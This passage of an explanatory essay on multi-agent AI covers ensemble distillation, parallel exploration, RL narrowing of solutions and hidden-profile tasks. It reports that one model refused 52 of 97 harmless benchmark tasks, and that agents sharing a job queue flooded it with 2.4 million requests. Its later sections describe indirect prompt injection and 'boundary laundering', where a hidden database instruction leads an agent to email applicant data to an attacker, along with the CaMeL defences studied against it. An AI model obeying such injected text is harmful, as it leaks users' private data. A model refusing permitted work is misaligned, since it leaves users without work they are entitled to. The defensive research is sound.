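This worked with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and with a translation system that chooses among 40,000 tokens. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the student was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for the ensemble of ten. Its warnings about unfamiliar inputs were less consistent. These are AUROC scores in percent, with both columns using a measure of disagreement:

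| Unfamiliar input | Ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, the hardest set of images | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet objects | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| English sentences with scrambled tokens | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Transcripts of spoken English | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| German text given to an English-to-German translator | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| French text given to the same translator | 73.6 | 60.1 |

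The student failed on ImageNet-O because it had to predict the ensemble members' disagreement without running them. Summarising the disagreement in a simpler form did no harm. When Ryabinin and colleagues calculated the proxy from the ensemble's actual predictions on those images, it scored 62.9, as good as the ensemble.

### Distilled uncertainty in language models

Recent work applies similar methods to language models, though mostly to narrow tasks. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, used Mistral 7B to classify short texts. One of their teachers was an ensemble whose members shared weights and differed only in their prompts. The Dirichlet student ran 11 to 36 times faster than this teacher and was about as accurate or slightly more so.

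The student also seemed to detect unfamiliar text better than its teacher. After the student was trained on Amazon reviews, its knowledge uncertainty distinguished those reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 47% for the teacher. But Nemani and colleagues point out that a perfect copy couldn't outperform its teacher, and they attribute the improvement to side effects of early stopping and the Dirichlet output. The result is therefore poor evidence that the student learned where the prompts disagreed.

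How the student divides its uncertainty supports that reading. On YouTube comments, the teacher's average data uncertainty was 0.17 and its knowledge uncertainty 0.08, while the student's were 0.57 and 0.03. The student correctly became less certain on these unfamiliar comments, but mostly classified that uncertainty as ambiguity in the data. Its output also keeps every $\alpha_c$ above 1, which limits its knowledge uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with an average prediction of 50%, that limit is about 0.28 bits, while the divided ensemble in the example had 0.92.

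A model that writes text has to produce its own candidate answers, unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list. *Dist2ill* (2025) trains a student to list several candidate answers in one pass, each with a probability aggregated over many of the teacher's reasoning traces. The list shows a user that other answers are plausible. But both ensembles in the example would produce the same list, with "yes" at 50% and "no" at 50%, because the probabilities are still averages.

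In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), students of ensembles of 300-million-parameter language models did better when trained on text written by individual members than on text from the averaged ensemble. Such a student still gives only one set of probabilities for the next token, with no separate measure of how much the ensemble's members disagree.

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several distilled models instead of one. To estimate the knowledge uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers trained six smaller models on its answers to school mathematics problems. Their estimate adds the disagreement among the six models to the distance between the six models' average and the large model's average, which another distilled model approximates.

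Giving each of the six small models a separate part of the training data reduced the estimation error to 0.204, from 0.327 without training. When all six trained on the same data and differed only in random noise added to their starting weights, the error was 0.317 and they almost stopped disagreeing. But combining separate data with the noise gave an error of 0.314, so separate data didn't reliably produce a large reduction.

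Better uncertainty estimates also didn't improve the detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 78.4% with the trained models and 78.5% with the untrained ones, though training improved the calibration of the resulting probabilities. Park and colleagues were estimating the uncertainty of an "ensemble" made of copies of one Llama model with random noise added to the weights. Independently trained models might disagree in ways that are harder to imitate.

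### Predicted disagreement and actual disagreement

A model's internal representation of an input contains some information about whether other models would represent it differently. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, studied this with image models. For each image, they listed the 50 reference images that each model represented most similarly and measured how much the lists overlapped. They then trained a small network to predict the overlap from one model's representation alone.

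The correlation between predicted and actual overlap was 0.71 to 0.75 on familiar kinds of images and 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other datasets. The correlation held up under mild noise but fell to 0.39 under the heaviest. The predictions still tracked an image classifier's errors slightly better than measured disagreement did, but they were least reliable on badly degraded images, where a user would most want a warning.

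Together with the gaps around the spirals and the weak scores on ImageNet-O and French text, these results are good evidence that predicted disagreement can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, at least for image classifiers and translators. There are exceptions, such as the speech transcripts, where the student did better than the ensemble.

Keeping the members separate also helps when a student misrepresents an input, because the student computes its answer and its estimate of disagreement with the same weights. Suppose its early layers represent a new kind of vehicle as an ordinary car. It will answer "car" and predict that its teachers agree, because they agreed about cars in training. Hydra has the same weakness if the mistake occurs in the shared body, since every head receives the same faulty representation. Separately trained teachers might represent the vehicle differently, and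 their disagreement would come from processing this vehicle, whereas the student's estimate is based on how much they disagreed about similar inputs in training.

These experiments measured how well a signal identified unfamiliar inputs or tracked errors overall, but none directly tested whether the two failures coincide. A direct test would collect new kinds of inputs on which the student is wrong, then compare how often the student predicted that its teachers would agree and how often they did. The comparison matters because separate models can also all make the same mistake. Keeping them separate makes this less likely only to the extent that they represent the input differently.

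### Ensembles that hardly disagree

If the members of an ensemble almost always agree, little disagreement is lost by distilling them into one model. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) make this point about large image classifiers, which can fit their training data almost perfectly and with high confidence: "there is no need in capturing diversity when there is none".

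That is correct for inputs on which the members agree, but a developer has to check for agreement on more than the training data. Malinin and colleagues note that ensembles usually disagree less on the data they trained on than on new data. Members that agree on every training example may still disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and a student distilled on the training examples would have had no chance to learn that disagreement.

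Larger language models disagree less, but the decline is slow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement by how much pooling several models' predictions improved on the average member. Across the families of public models fitted, disagreement was proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.118 and 0.200. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduced disagreement by only 24 to 37%. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games and mathematical proofs.

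Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only part of their avoidable error, because they all share the rest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the shared part shrinks faster than the other part as models grow. If so, disagreement accounts for a growing share of large models' avoidable error, and averaging it away discards more of the available warning. The size of the trend depends on how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model, which they could only estimate.

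How much disagreement there is to lose also depends on how the members were trained. In small language models, two networks that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately disagreed about 63% less than fully independent networks. By extrapolation, sharing the first 90% would reduce disagreement by about 82%. The same study continued training copies of models that were about five-eighths of the way through training. Copies that trained only small add-on adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies that trained all their weights. Because its members share most of their weights, an ensemble of adapters has less disagreement to lose in distillation.

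## Does parallel exploration need separate agents?

The differences that make disagreement within an ensemble informative can also help a team find something nobody has found yet, such as a proof, a security flaw or a faster program. Exploration means trying approaches different enough that one can succeed where another fails.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

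$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65.$$

If an approach has a 10% chance of working, ten agents that all use it still have a 10% chance, because they succeed or fail together. If the ten agents settle on five different approaches between them, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

Agents that coordinate can do better than agents that work independently. Suppose there are ten possible approaches and only one works. Ten agents that each pick at random find it 65% of the time, because some pick the same approach. If each tries a different one, they always find it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that agents will benefit in a similar way from telling one another which approaches look promising. But such messages can also lead every agent to try the same idea.

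These calculations count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they matter most when there is a way to identify a successful attempt, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. If the answer were chosen by vote instead, a correct answer that appeared in only one run out of ten would usually lose.

### When a group should not follow the best evidence

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued that a research community can do better if some of its members pursue a method that the evidence currently disfavours. Adding people to a method has diminishing returns, so the tenth person working on the favoured method may add less than the first person working on its rival.

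For example, suppose method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B a 30% chance. If a method is right, $n$ people working on it find the answer with probability $1 - 0.7^n$. With ten people, $n$ of them on A, the community succeeds with probability

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.7^{n}) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.7^{10-n}).$$

If all ten scientists follow the evidence and choose A, the community succeeds 58% of the time. With six on A and four on B, it succeeds 76% of the time. Kitcher suggested that personal ambition can produce such a division, since a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may prefer the method with fewer competitors. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt lack this incentive to choose different methods.

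Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects this division in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his simulations, each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better, observes how often it works, and shares the result with some of the others. Everyone then updates their beliefs. If a promising method happens to perform poorly early on and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

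A simplified example shows why sharing everything can be risky. A new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Ten laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if it works less than half the time. A laboratory that sees only its own results has about a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all ten do so is negligible. If the laboratories pool their results, the chance of dropping the treatment falls to about 1.7%, but in that case all ten drop it.

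In the simulations, groups that shared everything settled on a method fastest, but they chose the worse one more often than groups whose members heard from only a few neighbours. Stubborn initial beliefs could also keep a group from dropping a promising method too early. Groups that combined stubborn beliefs with sparse communication did badly because they took too long to agree.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, finds that sparse communication helps in Zollman's model only when the problem is hard, for instance when there are few scientists, small experiments and two methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, sharing everything is faster and about as reliable. The result also depends on the assumption that scientists never test the method they think is worse. If they occasionally did, new evidence would keep arriving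 and could correct an early mistake.

Kitcher's calculation doesn't require the scientists to hold different beliefs, either. A single planner with all the evidence could assign six people to A and four to B. The argument supports trying different approaches, but a developer might do that by giving ten runs of one network different instructions.

### Forty-five agents look for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received identical prompts. Each had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. Another agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. These are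 the results with Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but only the coordinating agents could search anywhere. About half of the 266 flaws they found were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents' advantage may come from choosing where to search rather than from communicating. Testing a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum would help distinguish these explanations.

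The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Assigning agents to areas they might not have chosen therefore seems to have been useful too.

According to Anthropic, the coordinating agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaws. They all started with the same weights and prompt, so these differences must have developed in their contexts, through chance, what they found in the code and what they read on the forum.

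### Copies that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model can also behave very similarly. When 30 of them started at the same time to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

A shared name is weak evidence of a shared approach, since two branches with the same name can contain different code. But if each name did stand for one approach, the 30 agents would have tried at most 13. With a 10% chance of success for each approach, the team would succeed at most 75% of the time, compared with 96% if all 30 agents had tried different approaches.

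Another experiment shows more clearly that agents can duplicate each other's work. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half of them built either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

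When agents compete for a limited resource, making the same choice can cause harm beyond wasted effort. Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and some checked it 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Most of these agents ran on the same model, with similar instructions and little history. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and may run on different companies' models. The experiments show that launching more agents isn't enough to produce variety, and that agents given a way to communicate may not use it to divide the work.

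### Separate populations of programs

Some AI search systems deliberately keep different lines of work apart. Google DeepMind's FunSearch repeatedly asks a language model to improve programs and scores the results with ordinary software. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to find a larger solution than any previously known to a version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a grid with no three on a line.

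FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called islands. Each step works as follows:

1. The software picks an island and takes two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, and the model writes a new version.
3. If the new program runs correctly, the software scores it and adds it to the island.

The software periodically discards all the programs on the worse half of the islands. It restarts each of those islands with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands. The islands share one model, whose weights never change. They differ in which earlier programs can enter the model's context.

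*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives the usual reason for using islands. In a single population, an early program with a high score may become the parent of most later ones, leaving other promising ideas unexplored. The paper also notes that the later system AlphaEvolve uses islands. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve maintains and improves a population of programs in much the same way. However, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's developers have published few details of how the islands work.

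The evidence for islands in FunSearch is suggestive but weak. In tests on a related problem, reported in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the full system found a complete solution in two of five runs, and a version with one island found none in five. If the two versions were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. The full system also found larger partial solutions on average. Removing either the evolution of programs or the fixed outline that the model fills in hurt performance more than removing the islands did.

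FunSearch also had to repeat entire searches. Only four of 140 runs found the record cap set in eight dimensions. At that rate, a team would need about 36 independent runs for a 65% chance of finding it.

Later tests of islands point in different directions:

- In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging the islands into one population hurt performance more than any other change. The task was to invent useful new columns for data tables.
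- *AdaEvolve* (2026) compares two islands with five. Two did better at packing circles into a square and five did better at processing signals, though the results varied between runs.
- In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), performance improved as the system more often combined programs from different islands. It was best at the highest rate tested, 50%.

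*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to Zollman's simulations. Its islands sent copies of good programs to two neighbours in a ring, to every other island, or to none. The task was to pack 32 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's reported result, and sending programs to every island was just slightly better on average than not sending them at all. Assumpção and colleagues conclude that too much exchange reduces diversity. That fits Zollman's argument, but they compared the arrangements on one packing problem, with a few runs of each.

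Much of this machinery may also be unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method. The first simple method sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

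Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these comparisons could easily change. They have stronger evidence that, on one problem, how people set up the search mattered more than which method they used. All the methods reached the same bound of 0.3521, where lower is better, and all reached 0.3482 after the researchers rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions.

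Independent attempts work badly when a model is unlikely to produce a good solution without feedback. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for what a learning agent should observe and what it should be rewarded for. On a medium-difficulty grid task, 30 independently sampled designs had an average success rate of 2.1%, and even the best of them fell far short of the 97% reached by the best design from an evolutionary search. This comparison shows that learning from scored attempts helps, but it doesn't test whether those attempts need separate islands.

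### Does reinforcement learning narrow the search?

A single network running in many contexts can explore only if its samples vary. Reinforcement learning might reduce that variety, because it makes successful answers more likely and can crowd out rarer ways of succeeding. Researchers have mostly studied this with verifiable rewards, where software checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on a program.

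They measure the range of problems a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Training can improve pass@1 while reducing pass@k for large $k$. Here is a made-up example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
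|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but worse for a team that can check 100.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

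A model that makes enough attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they examined. They also tried making the trained model's word choices more random to match the base model's variety, but this only slightly narrowed the gap.

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports a more optimistic finding, that longer reinforcement learning can produce strategies the base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling.

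*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how both findings could be right. It tracked problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new ones.

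They trace the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, a reasonable estimate of $p$ is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Raising $p$ further can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on the solutions it already produces most often. Across two difficult benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

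Their remedy gives most of the weight to problems the model has failed in all eight attempts. It penalises the failed answers, which pushes the model towards ones it hasn't tried. The table compares the remedy with GRPO, a standard method, using one 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages.

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
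| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| New method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The new method keeps most of the improvement in single answers and avoids the loss at 256 attempts. Its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, since the test has only 30.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe another obstacle. GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. If all the answers fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. Across five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Adding a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, then continuing with reinforcement learning, raised it 9.8 points above the base models. The models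 widened their range with outside help, so this doesn't show that they could have done it alone.

Other recent results mostly suggest that training causes both narrowing and modest discovery. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 GSM8K problems it had previously got wrong. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add some reasoning ability, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

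A model can also lose one method of solving problems while still being able to solve them by another, and pass@k wouldn't show this. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes models that at first solved mathematical problems sometimes by writing code and sometimes in ordinary prose. During reinforcement learning, code steadily became rarer until prose dominated. This loss could matter on a new problem where only code would work.

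Training can be more effective when a model starts with several approaches. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught some models to reason forwards from the given facts, some to reason backwards from the goal, and some to do both. On harder problems, reinforcement learning got the forward models to about 60% accuracy and the backward models to about 50%, where they stopped improving. The models that knew both approaches did better because they learned which one to use for each kind of problem.

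### Which separation exploration needs

Parallel exploration needs separate contexts more than it needs agents that are separate in any other way. FunSearch used one network for all its islands, and Anthropic used one for all 45 of its agents. The islands and agents explored different ideas because their contexts contained different material. Software has to control which earlier attempts go into the context for each new one, and it loses that control if the team is compiled into one continuous context.

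A model can sometimes see earlier attempts without doing worse. Gideoni and colleagues' second method showed the model some earlier attempts and did at least as well as independent sampling on most of the problems. But it chose a new random selection for each set of programs, so no single early attempt had to influence the whole search. Similarly, the successful teams in Wang and colleagues' experiments shared notes, but each agent kept its own context.

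Separate weights matter when one network's samples no longer include the useful approaches. If a network has a 0.1% chance of finding a solution on each attempt, about 1,050 attempts give it a 65% chance of finding it. If its chance is zero, more attempts won't help. A network with different training might then succeed, or the same network might succeed with new information or a hint from a person.

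Replacing a search team with one model trained on its winning solutions carries a similar risk to reinforcement learning, because the training data may leave out less common approaches. But distillation can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a student trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, even with many attempts. Because the teacher was stronger, the result doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the best work of its own copies. A developer could reduce the risk by training on several different solutions to each problem, as Luo and colleagues did in one version of AgentArk.

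A developer can't tell from average scores whether the folded model has lost part of the team's range of approaches. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained model can't. A developer could compare the team and the folded model in the same way, by giving both many attempts at new problems and recording which approaches each uses. If the folded model has lost some approaches, the developer can keep the old weights for hard problems whose solutions software can check, and use the folded model when one good answer is enough.

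## What can agents do only because they do not share all they know?

An agent can tell its teammates something new only if it has evidence they lack, which is the point of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition on private evidence. But when a developer could give every document to one agent, dividing the documents among several usually leads to worse decisions. Still, a few jobs depend on an agent not knowing something. A planner can't obey a malicious instruction it never reads, and two lying agents have trouble keeping their stories consistent if neither hears what the other is asked.

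### When dividing the facts only hurts

Psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared facts point to the wrong option, to measure this handicap in people. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four weaknesses, but candidate A had eight strengths and the other two had four each. In some groups every student read all of this information, while in others each student saw only two of A's strengths but all four of A's weaknesses. A therefore looked bad to most of them, although together they knew about all eight strengths.

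Of the 18 groups that had read everything, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. In groups whose partial facts all pointed to candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after, even though the researchers had warned the students that their teammates might know different things.

Groups discuss shared facts more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four students has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus also argue that people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 later studies, in which dividing the facts among members made groups eight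 times less likely to reach the best decision.

Language models have this weakness too. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes North Hill look like a bad choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents have to combine these two facts to rule out the bridge.

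The researchers also gave three of these tasks to people. GPT-4.1 did better than individual people when given all the facts (73% vs. 60%), but groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse than groups of people when the facts were divided among the members (23% vs. 39%).

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, forcing every agent to list everything it knew in its first message raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was much less effective, with accuracy reaching 46.7% in a test on three tasks. Adding one agent told to disagree doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on such tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Larger groups also seemed to gain less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, though there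 were only a few tasks at each of those sizes.

Most of these models are now old, and Anthropic found a large improvement in one newer model in 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property, with 400 trials per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. One agent with all the facts came close to 100%.

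Even the best groups therefore gained nothing from having their facts divided, so a developer who is allowed to pool the facts should do so. If privacy rules or ownership prevent pooling, the results of Li and colleagues suggest making each agent list everything it may share before the discussion starts, instead of relying on the discussion to reveal it.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

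Pooling everything that agents read is a mistake when some of the text may be hostile. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or database that an agent will read while doing something else. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but the models may still follow them. Developers can also prevent the model that chooses the actions from ever seeing the text.

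CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes the second approach. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL adds security checks to an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent into a model that plans and a model that reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but no applicant data. It writes a short program that queries the database, has the result summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
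2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the database's reply in a variable, which the planning model can't read.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the reply and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks labels on the data that record where each value came from and who may read it.

If one applicant's entry contains an instruction to email the whole list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But it can only write a strange summary, because the program has no step that sends an email.

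*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is, but it can still influence which planned steps the software takes. If the program pays an invoice whenever the invoice is overdue, a false date can trigger a payment. Untrusted text can also make the content wrong, for instance by making a weak applicant sound strong. The labels on the data can stop a private value from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but they don't show whether the value is true.

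Planning is harder when the planner must write a program to handle data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of every tool's output format before the design worked reasonably well. A request to carry out whatever tasks an email lists is hard to plan in advance because the planner isn't allowed to read the list.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an agent using CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on a standard set of single-agent tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a much larger loss on industrial tasks for a team with a lead agent and four specialists. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

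CaMeL requires separate contexts and separate access, with software that enforces both. It doesn't require two networks, and in these experiments the same model played both roles. If the two roles shared one context, the attacker's text would reach the model that chooses the actions, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### How a team can undo the protection

A team in which every agent uses CaMeL can still be insecure. In one demonstration, a lead agent got applicant data from a database agent, had the data summarised, and pasted the summary into a message to a notification agent. The lead agent's planner never saw the summary. But the notification agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planner read the summary, including an instruction the attacker had hidden in the database. That planner then added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

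Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source of data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's output to another tool.

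The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which it doesn't. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows the percentage of 949 trials in which attacks succeeded, for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
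| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. Closing that gap lowered the agents' success rate on the industrial tasks by only a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

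GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no protection, but this does not show that good training makes the separation unnecessary, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large trials where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every leading model. Caution can also make a model less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Training makes attacks less likely to work, while withholding information from the planner rules out one kind of attack for as long as the software works correctly.

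### Secrets that no single agent holds

Restricted access can also protect a secret from the agents themselves. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) describes Shamir secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret among several parties so that no small group of them can learn anything about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the arithmetic wraps around at 11, so that 13 counts as 2. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and gives agent $x$ the share

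$$p(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}.$$

Agents 1, 2 and 3 get 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can work out the line and find the secret, which is the line's value at $x = 0$. Agent 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the random number makes 10. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that equally well, so an attacker who takes over agent 1 learns nothing about the secret.

The agents can calculate with numbers that none of them knows. If two companies split their sales figures among the agents in this way, each agent can add its two shares, and the results are shares of the total. Wigderson, Ben-Or and Goldwasser extended the idea from sums to any function. Their method works if each pair of parties has a private channel and fewer than a third of the parties are malicious.

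These protections are lost if all the shares are put in one context, since whoever controls that context has the secret. The mathematics requires only that the agents have separate access, so they could all be copies of one network. But the guarantee depends on how many agents an attacker controls. If the same injected text can take over every copy, an attacker who can reach all three agents may get the second share as easily as the first. Using agents with different weights might help, to the extent that different attacks are needed to fool them.

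### Questioning witnesses separately

Ignorance can also make agents easier to check. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes through a world it couldn't observe, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

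These scouts followed a script, but a cleverer liar that knew what the others could check would lie only about what they couldn't. Police question suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2018) describes this practice as the inspiration for a branch of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions one or more provers and decides whether to believe a claim. The provers have unlimited computing power and may lie. If the claim is true, honest provers must be able to convince the verifier almost every time. If it is false, any provers must have only a small chance of convincing the verifier.

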